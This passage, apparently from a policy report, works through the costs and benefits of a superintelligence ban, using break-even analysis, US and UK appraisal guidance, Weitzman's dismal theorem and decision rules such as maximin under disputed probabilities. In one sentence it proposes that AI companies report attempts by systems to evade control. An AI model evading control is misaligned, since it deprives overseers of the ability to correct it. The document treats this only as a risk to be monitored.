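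Safety tests have to be reliable enough to justify lifting a ban. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes each test 80% of the time, so it has a 51% chance of passing three in a row. An official who initially thought a 20% risk and a 1% risk equally likely would still, after three passes, put a 35% chance on the 20% risk. A law that lifts the ban once there is evidence of safety therefore has to specify how much evidence is enough and who checks it. The Statement on Superintelligence sets no criteria for scientific consensus or public support, so a government that adopted its wording could end up with a permanent ban or a very short one, depending on who interpreted it.

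## Effects that can be measured and effects that cannot

Leaving out effects that are hard to measure can by itself decide the result of a cost-benefit analysis. An official might be able to measure what a superintelligence ban costs businesses, but not the growth it forgoes or the catastrophe it might prevent, and might think it cautious to omit both.

### Four groups of effects

| | Costs of a ban | Benefits of a ban |
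|---|---|---|
| Measurable | Lost profits, idle equipment, enforcement, time that workers spend between jobs | Lower emissions from data centres, fewer security incidents during testing |
| Speculative | Forgone gains from superintelligence | Lower chance of catastrophe |

Even the measurable costs are easy to overstate. Suppose companies would take in $50 billion a year from systems that a ban forbids, and would spend $40 billion of it on chips, electricity and staff. The country would lose the $10 billion of profit, anything the products would have been worth to customers above their price, and any value the chips and staff lose by moving to their next-best use. The $50 billion is the wrong measure of the loss because other businesses could use most of the chips, electricity and staff.

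The UK government's Green Book has similar rules. Officials ignore money a company has already spent on a data centre and ask what else the building could be used for. They also normally assume that a worker who takes a new job leaves another one, so new jobs add nothing to the national total. By the same reasoning, most engineers who lost their jobs under a ban would find others, and the lasting cost would be any fall in the value of what they produce.

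Few of a ban's benefits can be measured. One is lower carbon emissions, which British departments value at roughly £260 a tonne. If a ban closed a data centre that emitted a million tonnes a year, the saving would be worth about £260 million a year. That saving would disappear if the owner ran legal AI on the same machines. An appraisal could therefore include a precise figure for emissions without any figure for the ban's effect on human survival.

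The next table shows how much the result depends on which groups an analyst counts. It uses measurable costs of $0.2 trillion and measurable benefits of $0.02 trillion. All the amounts are hypothetical, and the speculative ones are already weighted by the probability of each outcome.

| Effects counted | Net benefit if forgone gains are $6 trillion and lower risk is worth $8 trillion | Net benefit if forgone gains are $8 trillion and lower risk is worth $6 trillion |
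|---|---|---|
| Measurable effects only | −$0.18 trillion | −$0.18 trillion |
| Measurable effects and forgone gains | −$6.18 trillion | −$8.18 trillion |
| Measurable effects and lower risk | $7.82 trillion | $5.82 trillion |
| All effects | $1.82 trillion | −$2.18 trillion |

If the analyst counts only measurable effects, the ban fails in both cases. Adding only the forgone gains makes it fail by more, and adding only the lower risk makes it pass easily. None of these partial totals changes sign when the speculative amounts are swapped, so the analyst cannot use any of them to tell whether the ban is worthwhile.

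People on both sides are selective about which speculative effects they count. A supporter of a ban may dismiss forecasts of explosive growth as hype but rely on surveys about extinction, while an opponent may call extinction science fiction but cite trillions of dollars in lost output. Both outcomes depend on developers building superintelligence, so an analyst who thinks its arrival is too uncertain to count the dangers has to treat it as equally uncertain when counting the gains.

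An opponent could answer that growth is less speculative than extinction, because electricity and computers both made people richer and no technology has killed everyone. This is a good argument for counting moderate gains but a weak one for counting growth of 30% a year, which also has no precedent. Most of the expected loss of income in the earlier growth scenarios came from such a boom.

### What official guidance requires

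Under Bolten's *OMB Circular No. A-4, "Regulatory Analysis"* (2003), US agencies should put a money value on each important effect if they can. If they cannot, they should quantify it in other units, such as deaths or accidents, and if they cannot do that either, they should describe the effect, including its timing and likelihood. When unquantified effects influence the decision, the agency has to explain why. The Circular accepts that the best option may then not be the one with the highest monetary net benefit.

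OMB's 2023 version of Circular A-4, since rescinded, similarly warned that an incomplete calculation may summarise an option's net benefits badly. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that an earlier draft made the stronger claim that relying on a materially incomplete analysis could be misleading, but OMB removed it.

The 2003 Circular also requires a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty for rules with effects above $1 billion a year. Analysts give each uncertain input a range of values with probabilities, calculate the result for many combinations, and report how widely the results vary. Jones used this method to study AI safety spending, and in a third of the simulations the best amount to spend was zero. Analysts may use expert judgement where they have no data.

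The requirement was controversial when OMB introduced it. The Center for Effective Government objected in *OMB Finalizes Changes to Regulatory Decision-Making* that the threshold was "seemingly arbitrary" and that the extra work would delay rules that save lives. Delay would matter a great deal for a superintelligence ban if developers were close to building superintelligence. The simulation's results would also depend on experts' opinions about risk, so it would show how much those opinions differ but not which expert was right.

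British guidance similarly uses money values first, then other numbers, then words. It calls effects that officials cannot express in money "unmonetisable", and gives national security as an example of an effect that generally is. For defence, departments typically use cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares what each option costs and how well it meets an objective, without pricing the objective. The Green Book also asks officials to consider rare, extreme outcomes such as pandemics, and warns that ordinary confidence intervals often fail to capture them.

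Forgone growth has the opposite problem. Officials should not count changes in GDP when they compare options, because most proposals are too small to affect the whole economy and nobody can credibly estimate the difference. This rule is sensible for a road project. If an official applied it to a superintelligence ban and also treated catastrophe as unmonetisable, the calculation would leave out both speculative groups, and the ban in the example above would have a benefit-cost ratio of 0.1.

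The 2026 Green Book sets no minimum ratio, so even a ratio that low would not automatically defeat the ban. HM Treasury expects the reduced emphasis on ratios to affect decisions on projects such as Northern Powerhouse Rail, a planned set of rail improvements in the north of England. With less emphasis on ratios, ministers could decide that a ban's unmonetised safety benefits are large enough to justify it, but they would have little help in making that judgement.

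Britain's method of valuing carbon emissions offers a possible way around the problem. The United States used to value emissions by estimating the damage they would do over centuries, a figure called the social cost of carbon. President Trump condemned that calculation in a January 2025 order, and Clark (2025) repeats the order's judgement that it has "a poor basis in empirical science" in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*. Britain avoids much of that dispute by basing its carbon value on the cost of meeting Parliament's emissions targets instead of on estimated damage.

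A legislature could treat AI similarly by setting a maximum acceptable risk of catastrophe and asking officials to find the cheapest way to stay below it. Officials would then not need to put a monetary value on extinction, but they would still need to estimate how much each policy lowered the risk. Legislators would have to weigh safety against growth themselves when they chose the maximum.

### Break-even analysis

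In both countries, analysts who cannot estimate a benefit can use break-even analysis, as in the example of the saw guards. British officials call the result a switching value, and have to explain whether past evidence makes it likely or unlikely. With all amounts in present values:

Break-even value of unmeasured benefits = costs − measured benefits

If the unmeasured benefit is a lower chance of disaster, analysts can express the result as a probability:

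Break-even fall in risk = (costs − measured benefits) / loss if the disaster happens

The costs have to include forgone growth, which is just as hard to measure, so an analyst should show how the break-even figure changes with the growth estimate. The next table shows this for the imaginary ban above, whose measurable costs exceed its measurable benefits by $0.18 trillion. It uses two of the earlier values for lowering Americans' risk by one percentage point, $36 trillion and Shulman and Thornley's cautious $6.5 trillion.

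| Expected growth forgone | Break-even fall in risk, at $36 trillion per point | Break-even fall in risk, at $6.5 trillion per point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 points | 0.03 points |
| $6 trillion | 0.17 points | 0.95 points |
| $60 trillion | 1.7 points | 9.3 points |

A supporter of a ban who left out growth could claim that it has to lower the risk by only 1 chance in 20,000. With $60 trillion of forgone growth and the cautious value of safety, it would have to lower the risk by almost one chance in ten. (The true requirement would be somewhat higher than 9.3 points, because people cannot keep paying in proportion as the risk gets larger.)

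The Circular also lets analysts ask the reverse question of how large an unmeasured cost would make a rule fail. A ban that lowered the risk by half a percentage point, a benefit worth $18 trillion at the higher value, would fail if the expected growth forgone exceeded about $17.8 trillion. Publishing both thresholds makes it harder for either side to hide an assumption.

### Break-even analysis of security rules

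The US Department of Homeland Security has long used break-even analysis because nobody can say how many terrorist attacks a new rule will prevent. In its *Draft Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulation* (2003), OMB asked the public how to improve the analysis of homeland security rules and of emerging risks. The department later used break-even analysis for rules including those on passports at land borders and body scanners at airports. It put money values on costs such as equipment and travellers' time, then reported how often a rule would have to prevent an attack of a given size for its benefits to equal its costs.

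The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart criticised American security spending for failing such tests. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), they put the increase in domestic security spending since the attacks of September 2001 at about $75 billion a year. They assumed that it removed 45% of the remaining risk, which they considered generous. If the typical attack would do $100 million of damage, like a successful car bomb in Times Square, the number of attacks that would otherwise occur has to be:

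$75 billion / (0.45 × $100 million) = 1,667 a year

That is more than four a day, far more than the country has experienced. They reached a similar conclusion about body scanners, which they expected to cost $1.2 billion a year. To justify that cost, the scanners would have to stop more than one otherwise successful bombing from an American airport every two years.

These results depend heavily on the assumed damage. With a loss of $200 billion per attack, roughly the scale of September 2001, the same formula gives a break-even point of less than one attack a year. An agency that considers only the worst attacks can make almost any measure appear to break even, and Mueller and Stewart accuse officials of focusing on these attacks and neglecting how unlikely they are.

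The same criticism applies to a superintelligence ban because extinction is the largest loss an analyst can enter. With the higher value of safety and $6 trillion of forgone growth, the ban had to reduce the risk by 0.17 percentage points to break even. That is almost half of the total risk if an appraiser accepts the superforecasters' median estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, but less than 2% of it if the risk is 10%. An appraisal should therefore report the break-even figure both in percentage points and as a share of the risk that exists without a ban.

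Security analysts also have evidence that someone appraising an AI ban lacks. They can compare a break-even figure of four attacks a day with the number that police and intelligence services record. No one has a comparable record of attempted extinctions, so an unreasonable break-even figure for a ban would be much harder to recognise.

### Rules that count only costs

Some official limits on regulation leave out benefits. Executive Order 14192 requires an American agency that proposes a new regulation to identify at least ten old ones for repeal. OMB's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025) repeats the order's second requirement, that the total added cost of the regulations agencies completed in fiscal year 2025 be significantly less than zero. These limits apply in addition to the ordinary comparison of costs and benefits.

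The government reported the first results in *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192*. Agencies completed 646 deregulatory actions and 5 regulatory ones, and claimed savings with a present value of $211.8 billion, about 61% of it from the Treasury Department. The report's table has a column for costs and savings but none for benefits. If an agency repealed a rule that cost companies $1 billion and prevented $3 billion of harm, it would therefore record a saving of $1 billion.

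In the 129-to-1 ratio, an action counts as regulatory only if it is significant and adds costs, but any completed action, however small, counts as deregulatory if it lowers total costs. The stated aim is to encourage agencies to remove minor burdens as well as major ones.

A superintelligence ban would do badly in this system. The accounts treat an indefinite cost as continuing forever and discount it at 7%, so the whole year's savings equal about $14.8 billion a year. Rules enforcing a permanent ban at a cost of $15 billion a year would have cancelled all those savings, even if the ban prevented a catastrophe. The director of OMB determines whether agencies have met the limit, so the outcome would depend heavily on whether the director counted forgone growth as a cost.

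The cost counted for a ban would also depend on its length. *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* compares a new rule that costs $200 million a year indefinitely with a one-year delay of another rule, which saves $200 million once. The two cancel out in the first year but not afterwards, so the accounts put all costs and savings on a common timescale. At a 7% discount rate, the permanent rule costs about $2.9 billion. By the same method, a ban that cost $15 billion a year would count as about $105 billion if it lasted ten years and $214 billion if it were permanent.

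The cap might not stop a ban. The order exempts national security rules, and it also lets agencies exceed their cost allowance where the law requires a regulation or the director gives written approval. If Congress passed a ban, agencies could exceed the allowance for any regulations the statute required.

British governments have used comparable limits. From 2011, departments had to offset each pound of new cost to business with a pound of savings, and ministers later raised the ratio to two and then three. Departments still report a measure called the equivalent annual net direct cost to business. An AI developer's lost profits would probably count as a direct cost of a ban, while slower growth in companies that might have used its products would be indirect. The measure also excludes lives saved, so it would show a cost to business but omit most of the forgone growth and any safety benefit.

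Supporters of cost limits reply that agencies overlook costs more often than benefits. Crews (2023), in *OMB Circular A-4 Leaves Out Most of the Regulatory Costberg*, argues that most regulatory costs are impossible to quantify and that agencies ignore their total. The economist Casey Mulligan estimates the cost of Biden-era rules at $5.8 trillion, and thinks agencies miss much of it because they often count only paperwork. Forgone growth from superintelligence is the kind of cost these critics have in mind. Their argument supports counting that growth fully, but it doesn't justify omitting the danger of superintelligence.

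Leaving out benefits also affects estimates of growth. The White House's *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026) calculates that the savings from repealing a group of Biden-era rules would equal the gain from adding 0.29 percentage points to annual American growth for 20 years, which would leave GDP about 6% higher. The calculation assumes that the rules bring no market benefits, an assumption the paper concedes in a footnote is "surely violated in practice". An opponent of a superintelligence ban who used the same method would estimate the ban's gross cost.

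The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* criticises the programme from the free-market side. It expects the public will generally lack detailed analysis of the health, safety and environmental risks that deregulation may create. It adds that earlier administrations also sometimes let a president's priorities override good analysis. According to National Law Review, OMB has encouraged agencies to cite greater liberty and market flexibility as benefits of deregulation. Those benefits are at least as hard to measure as the safety that the accounts omit.

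### Earlier assessments

The European Commission published the best-known official assessment of an AI law in April 2021, with its proposal for the AI Act. It estimated that a company supplying a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000 would pay €6,000 to €7,000 to comply, and that total compliance costs would be €100 million to €500 million by 2025. It described the main benefits, greater safety and protection of fundamental rights, without giving them a money value. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, responded that the law would cost €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the study behind the Commission's figures replied that the think tank had applied their numbers to far too many systems. The dispute was only about costs, and settling it would not have shown whether the law was worthwhile.

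In 2024, California's privacy regulator estimated the costs and benefits of a package of rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments, and automated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. It expected the package to cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year, and savings from reduced cybercrime to grow from $1.5 billion in 2027 to $66.3 billion in 2036. Those savings came from better cybersecurity. The regulator put no dollar value on the fairer treatment that people might get from the automated-decision rules, which it narrowed in 2025 before adopting them. A government that combined a superintelligence ban with ordinary security standards would have to appraise the two separately, or the measurable benefits of the standards could make the ban look better than it was.

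A closer precedent is the American rule of January 2025 that would have limited exports of advanced AI chips to most countries. It would have reduced sales, which companies could measure, for a gain in national security that nobody could measure. The Commerce Department does not appear to have published a monetary estimate of either effect before announcing in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Companies can produce such figures quickly. When the government separately restricted one of Nvidia's chips in April 2025, the company told investors within days to expect a charge of about $5.5 billion. If a government publishes no analysis, the only figures in the debate may come from the firms that would lose sales.

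The US Environmental Protection Agency has moved in the opposite direction from California by removing values it once used. In January 2026, it decided to describe a measurable benefit of reducing ozone and fine particles in words instead of giving it a value. Cleaner air still prevents deaths, but the total no longer counts that benefit against industry's costs. The agency could have shown that the old figures were uncertain by reporting a wide range instead.

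The agency had already told users of its COBRA tool in September 2025 to discount health benefits at 3% and 7% instead of the default 2%, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. A health benefit of $100 in 20 years is worth $67 today at 2%, $55 at 3% and $26 at 7%. This change reduces the value of later benefits but keeps them in the calculation, so a reader who disagrees can put the old rate back, which would be impossible if the benefits had no number.

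### Whether speculative numbers inform or mislead

Economists and lawyers have argued over a similar problem in financial regulation. Rules on banks have measurable costs, such as less lending, and their main benefit is a lower chance of a rare and very expensive crisis. The dispute has legal consequences. In 2011 a federal appeals court struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that would have helped shareholders nominate company directors, partly because the commission had neither quantified certain costs nor explained why it could not.

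John Coates, a law professor at Harvard, examined six major financial rules in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation* (2015). He concluded that nobody could produce precise and reliable estimates for such rules, because analysts would have to draw causal conclusions from poor data or use economic models whose results change greatly with their assumptions. He called the results "guesstimates", and worried that agencies and their critics would use numbers to disguise judgements they ought to defend openly. He did not object to agencies listing costs and benefits and thinking carefully about them.

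Eric Posner, a lawyer, and Glen Weyl, an economist, took the other side and proposed that regulators estimate the "cost of a statistical financial crisis". Carpenter and colleagues cite this phrase when they describe fields with established ways of measuring risk. Like the value of a statistical life, the estimate would give agencies one figure to use for every rule that makes a crisis slightly less likely. Posner and Weyl argue that regulators already weigh the cost of a rule against the risk of a crisis whenever they set a bank's capital requirement, and that a published figure would make those choices more consistent and easier to challenge.

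The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, made a similar calculation in 2010. It reviewed estimates of the cost of past banking crises and worked out the value of lowering the yearly chance of a crisis by one percentage point.

| How long the damage from a crisis lasts | Total loss, share of one year's output | Yearly value of cutting the chance by one point |
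|---|---|---|
| It is temporary | 19% | 0.2% of output |
| Some of it is permanent | 63% | 0.6% of output |
| Much of it is permanent | 158% | 1.6% of output |

Coates could point out that the benefit in this table varies eightfold with an assumption that economists cannot settle. Posner and Weyl could answer that even the lowest row is useful, because a rule that costs 0.1% of output and lowers the chance by one percentage point would pass in every case.

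Someone appraising a superintelligence ban can use Posner and Weyl's method for only part of the problem. Official values of a statistical life give a starting point for valuing the loss if everyone dies. The Basel Committee could also use dozens of past crises to estimate how likely another was and whether better-funded banks would suffer fewer, but there is no similar record for estimating how likely extinction is or how much a ban would reduce the risk. Coates's objection is therefore stronger for a ban than it was for bank regulation, at least against an appraisal that presents one central estimate of net benefit.

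His objection is weaker against break-even figures, because they aren't predictions. A statement that a ban passes if it lowers the risk by at least 0.17 percentage points and forgoes no more than $6 trillion of growth shows readers what they would have to believe. It also keeps an omitted effect from being counted as zero when nobody has argued that it is zero. But it can mislead if officials cite the threshold as evidence that the ban would meet it.

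Some effects that are now speculative may become measurable. Carpenter and colleagues note that medicine took more than a century to develop the shared definitions and reporting systems that let doctors count the side effects of drugs. They divide possible AI disasters into those that have happened, those that have been imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies only on past events gives no weight to the last two groups, however much damage they might do. A government that required AI companies to report break-ins, failed safeguards and attempts by systems to evade control could start to estimate how often these occur and what they cost. Such reports would improve estimates of the smaller harms much sooner than estimates of extinction.

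## Decision rules when probabilities are not agreed

Expected values, which weight each outcome by its probability, work well for regulating table saws, because a labour ministry can estimate the risk from past injuries. Superintelligence has no such record, and estimates of the chance of extinction from AI range from 0.38% to more than 10%. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) uses the term deep uncertainty for cases where analysts cannot quantify the probabilities with reasonable confidence. It calls these cases a major blind spot in American regulatory analysis, and says decision science has no agreed way to handle them when the outcome could be catastrophic.

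### Three experts who disagree

The next table compares a ban with no ban in three possible futures. The numbers are hypothetical and measure welfare relative to a world with legal AI alone. Enforcing the ban lowers welfare by 1 in every future, and for simplicity we assume the ban always works.

| | AI is safe and very productive | AI is safe and modestly useful | AI is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
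| No ban | 300 | 5 | −200 |
| Ban | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose that three experts accept these values but disagree about the probabilities.

| Expert | Chance of very productive AI | Chance of catastrophe | Expected value without a ban | Expected value with a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 20% | 1% | 62 | −1 |
| Sceptic | 1% | 1% | 5.9 | −1 |
| Pessimist | 10% | 40% | −47.5 | −1 |

If the government gives each expert equal weight, its decision depends on which experts it consults. With all of them included, the average without a ban is 6.8, so it should allow development. If it had not consulted the optimist, the average would be −20.8 and it should impose the ban.

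### When the expected loss is infinite

Expected value can also fail in a more basic way, because under certain conditions the expected harm from a possible catastrophe has no upper limit. The economist Martin Weitzman proved this result, which he called the dismal theorem, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009).

Weitzman starts from the fact that analysts have only a limited number of observations from which to estimate how widely outcomes vary, and few or none of these are extreme disasters. The true spread could be larger than they estimate. Allowing for this gives the distribution a fat tail, meaning that probability falls more slowly than exponentially as outcomes get worse. Weitzman combines this with the standard utility function, under which the value of an extra pound, 1 / c^μ, grows without limit as consumption, c, approaches zero.

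Expected value of an extra pound = sum over outcomes of probability × 1 / c^μ

The table shows how this sum behaves when μ is 2. The probabilities are made up.

| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra pound | Probability, slow decline | Added to the sum | Probability, fast decline | Added to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 100 | 1% | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| A hundredth | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.001% | 0.1 |
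| A thousandth | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 0.000001% | 0.01 |

With the slow decline, each worse outcome adds ten times as much as the one before, so the sum is infinite, whereas with the fast decline it converges to about 1.1. Weitzman's own distribution has an even fatter tail than the slow decline, and no finite amount of data solves the problem. Taken literally, the theorem implies that people should give up nearly all their income for a slightly lower risk.

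Weitzman removes the infinity by assuming a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. If μ is 2 and people value their lives at 100 years' consumption, that minimum is about 1% of present consumption. If the survival of civilisation is worth 1,000 years' consumption per person, the minimum is about 0.1%. The result is then finite but depends heavily on a value that nobody knows. In *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* (2013), Weitzman called the infinite result "absurd" and defended the theorem as a warning against ignoring extreme outcomes.

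Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. He examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and calculated that for a typical estimate of the tail, μ would have to be at least 4 for the expected value of extra consumption to be infinite. Economists normally use lower values. However, the most severe declines had a fatter tail, and none threatened the whole world, so this record is weak evidence about superintelligence.

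Nordhaus also noted that Weitzman's proof does not include any policy. If an asteroid is too big to deflect, the damage is the same whatever a government does, so that damage should not affect the government's choice of policy.

In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) argues that an extra pound can be worth a great deal to a starving person but not an infinite amount. He compares a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed forecast of global warming, each with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. The chance of more than 20°C is 1.7% in the fat-tailed forecast and 0.0045% in the thin-tailed one. If the value of an extra pound stops rising once warming reaches some level below about 10°C, the thin-tailed forecast justifies spending more to prevent warming. A fat tail therefore does not by itself prove that a government should do more.

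An appraiser who uses the official value of a statistical life caps the loss from extinction at about $4,800 trillion for Americans alive today, so the dismal theorem gives that appraiser no separate reason to support a ban. The theorem could apply again if the appraiser counted an unlimited number of future generations.

Expected gains can also be infinite. The utility function limits gains only when μ is above 1 and losses only when μ is below 1, so at exactly 1 it limits neither. An appraiser who adds up money without weighting it is using a μ of 0. If each tenfold rise in income is then a tenth as likely as the one before, each step adds about the same amount to the expected gain, and the total grows without limit. A developer could claim on this basis that any chance of superintelligence, however small, justifies any cost. If the expected gains and losses were both infinite, the net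 benefit would be undefined.

Nordhaus suggests a way to check whether an analysis covers enough unlikely outcomes. Planners deciding how far from a fault line to allow building could first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year, then lower the cut-off to 0.1% and 0.01%. If the recommended distance stops changing, they have included enough rare earthquakes. Someone appraising a ban could do the same by adding increasingly unlikely catastrophes and booms.

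### Rules that ignore probabilities

Under the maximin rule, an official chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. In the table with the three futures, the worst result is −200 without a ban and −1 with one, so the official should impose the ban. The choice would be the same even if very productive AI were worth 3 million and the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion, because the rule uses neither figure.

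The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, thinks that the rule would usually make people worse off, but finds it attractive under four conditions:

- The worst outcome is very bad and fairly likely.
- The worst outcome is very unlikely but so bad that preventing it is still worth the cost.
- The distribution has a fat tail.
- Nobody can assign probabilities at all, a situation known as Knightian uncertainty.

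Under the first two conditions, ordinary cost-benefit analysis could also justify removing the worst outcome, so maximin makes a difference mainly under the other two. Even then, Sunstein urges caution about maximin if removing a danger would also remove the chance of a "miracle", an extraordinarily good outcome, and this warning clearly applies to superintelligence.

Maximin favours a ban only if the worst result with a ban is better than the worst result without one. If a ban moved development to a careless rival, or prevented an AI that would have stopped a deadly pandemic, its worst result could also be −200, and maximin would not favour either option. If analysts cannot list every possible disaster, as Carpenter and colleagues warn, officials cannot be sure they have found the worst one.

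Minimax regret accounts for missed gains. Regret is the difference between what an option delivers and the best that any option would have delivered in the same future. The largest regret is 199 without a ban, if AI is catastrophic, and 301 with a ban, if AI would have been very productive. An official who wants to minimize the largest regret should therefore allow development, the opposite of the maximin answer.

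This result depends on how the analyst values income. Suppose that superintelligence would either raise incomes a thousandfold or kill everyone, and that a year of life is worth six years' consumption. If μ is 1, the thousandfold rise is worth 6.9 years' consumption for each year of life, so the larger regret comes from banning superintelligence. If μ is 2, the rise is worth only 1.0 years' consumption, and the larger regret comes from not banning it.

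Another weakness is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the answer. Suppose officials consider an extreme safety programme that turns a catastrophic system into a useful one worth 150, but costs 100 in either of the other futures. Its maximum regret is 400, so they reject it. But including it raises the maximum regret of having no ban to 350, because 150 is now the best possible result in the catastrophic future. The maximum regret of a ban is still 301, so the officials should now choose the ban.

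### Options that hold up under many assumptions

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision-making for problems such as planning long-term water supplies. Analysts test each option under many assumptions instead of trying to agree on one set of probabilities. They look for the conditions under which each option fails, then use what they find to design options that perform acceptably under most of the assumptions.

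Another option to consider is a ban that ends only on evidence of safety. Suppose that delay and false alarms reduce the value of very productive AI from 300 to 150 and the value of modest AI from 5 to 2. Suppose also that safety tests miss one catastrophic system in ten, so the average loss in the catastrophic future is 20. The table compares this conditional ban with the original options.

| Measure | No ban | Ban | Conditional ban | Best option |
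|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected value for the three experts | 6.8 | −1 | 14.2 | Conditional ban |
| Lowest expected value for any expert | −47.5 | −1 | 3.3 | Conditional ban |
| Worst result in any future (maximin) | −200 | −1 | −20 | Ban |
| Largest regret | 199 | 301 | 150 | Conditional ban |

The conditional ban is the only option all three experts expect to be better than a world with legal AI alone. The sceptic and the optimist would still prefer no ban. The result also depends on what counts as acceptable, since a minister willing to accept a loss of 1 for safety could also call the full ban robust.

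The analysts would next look for what could make the conditional ban fail. In the pessimist's view, the ban does worse than legal AI alone if the tests miss more than a fifth of catastrophic systems. Ministers could then ask how reliable the tests are, a question researchers may be able to answer sooner than they can agree on the chance of catastrophe.

In *Is artificial intelligence a hazardous technology?*, Herzog (2024) presents an economic model in which the best policy towards existential risk is either prohibition or no restriction, which seems to rule out compromises. This result follows largely from his assumption that each extra unit of protection reduces risk by the same amount, so if the first unit helps, every later one does too. In Jones's model of safety spending, each extra unit reduces risk by less than the one before, so the best policy is often between the two extremes.

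### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Suppose a supporter claims that a ban has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10^16 future lives. That is 10 million expected lives, worth $142 trillion at the US value of a statistical life, or more than four years of US GDP. An opponent could reply that superintelligence has a two-in-a-billion chance of making 10^16 good lives possible, which would reverse the result. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish one in a billion from two in a billion, yet these numbers would outweigh everything else in the appraisal.

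Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades someone to hand over their wallet by promising an absurdly large reward. In a similar example from Nordhaus, the utility function in the dismal theorem implies that people should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth is 1 in 10^20.

People usually raise this objection against worries about extinction, but it applies equally to explosive growth. In the earlier example of forgone growth, one scenario with a 5% chance accounted for 99% of the expected loss of income. But a 5% chance is not tiny, nor are most published estimates of the risk from AI, and governments regulate far smaller risks of death. The objection is strongest when someone multiplies a minute probability by a vast future population or an almost unlimited economy.

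A government could ignore any outcome below a fixed probability, but this creates its own problems. With a cut-off of 1%, lowering the chance of the boom in that example from 1% to 0.9% would reduce the expected gain from 1.06 years' income to 0.07. An analyst could also get a 1% risk ignored by dividing it into ten separate routes to disaster, each with a 0.1% chance. The government would have to apply the same cut-off to gains and losses. A 1% cut-off would exclude both the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction and a 0.38% chance of explosive growth.

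### The case for replacing cost-benefit analysis

Some economists think better decision rules are not enough. In *Deciding how to decide* (2020), Sharpe, Mercure and colleagues argue that cost-benefit analysis suits policies that leave the economy's structure unchanged, affect people in broadly similar ways, and have outcomes with known probabilities. A superintelligence ban meets none of these conditions.

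One proposal is to use risk-opportunity analysis when probabilities are not agreed. Analysts first map how the parts of the system affect each other, including feedbacks that speed up or slow down change. For a superintelligence ban, one feedback is AI that helps to build better AI. Analysts then estimate the direction, size and speed of the changes each policy might cause, and describe likely, best and worst cases. They report results such as income, deaths and influence abroad separately, without converting them into one total. Ministers weigh these results against the cost of acting and publish their reasons.

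Sharpe and colleagues' main example is a 2014 study of ways to replace coal power. It compared costs at a single moment and ranked gas first and solar last. They point out that the cost of solar power had fallen by 28% with each doubling of the amount installed worldwide, so subsidies for it could make later reductions in emissions cheaper. *Risk-opportunity analysis for transformative policy design and appraisal* (Mercure, Sharpe and colleagues, 2021), a later version of the research, treats conventional cost-benefit analysis as a special case of its method.

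The solar example is persuasive because engineers had decades of data on falling costs. There is no comparable record for superintelligence, so officials could use a map of feedbacks to check what to consider, but not to judge how strong each feedback was. Sharpe and colleagues also acknowledge that finance ministries may fear a bias towards action if departments can escape cost-benefit analysis by calling a policy transformational. Both supporters of a ban and a ministry that wanted to subsidise superintelligence could use the label this way.

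Defenders of cost-benefit analysis can reply that ministers have to trade safety against growth under either method, and that an explicit calculation lets others check how they made the trade. A reader who thinks very productive AI is worth 30 instead of 300, for example, can put that figure into the first table and find that the experts' average without a ban falls from 6.8 to −21.1. Written reasons are harder to test this way. But Sharpe and colleagues are right that putting money values on health or security involves moral choices, which analysts often make without telling ministers. An appraiser could avoid both problems by publishing the separate effects first, then any combined total with its assumptions listed.

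### What officials may recommend

Neither American nor British guidance gives officials a single rule for when experts disagree this much. The Center for Progressive Reform's reprint of the Legal Planet article calls the existing guidance "vague". The 2003 Circular A-4 was in force when the article appeared.

The Circular does allow agencies to present separate scenarios without probabilities when scientific uncertainty is too great to estimate them. Agencies should include any evidence about which scenario is more likely. An American analyst could therefore publish results for the optimist, the sceptic and the pessimist without averaging them. The agency could still recommend a ban because of its unmeasured benefits. It would have little precedent for relying on maximin alone, since Sunstein notes that maximin has had no formal role in American regulation.

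Britain's Green Book in force in 2020 already warned that cost-benefit analysis works less well for non-marginal changes, in a passage that Sharpe and colleagues quote. British officials can give ministers scenarios and switching values, and can base a recommendation on unmonetised effects. The Treasury's reviewers prefer explicit welfare analysis for transformational projects, but that would not settle the experts' disagreement because it still needs probabilities.

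Academics have not settled on a rule for officials to use. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), Sunstein wrote that readers might see his conclusion as a "(mildly desperate) request for help", especially from decision theorists. Until there is a settled rule, an official can recommend a ban, a conditional ban or no ban, as long as they state which probabilities or decision rule they relied on. For the imaginary ban above, the official could recommend the conditional version to ministers who trust the tests to catch at least four in five catastrophic systems. Ministers who cared only about avoiding the worst result would have reason to choose the full ban, but the official should tell them that they might be giving up 300 to avoid a risk that two of the three experts put at 1%.

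## An illustrative appraisal of a ten-year ban

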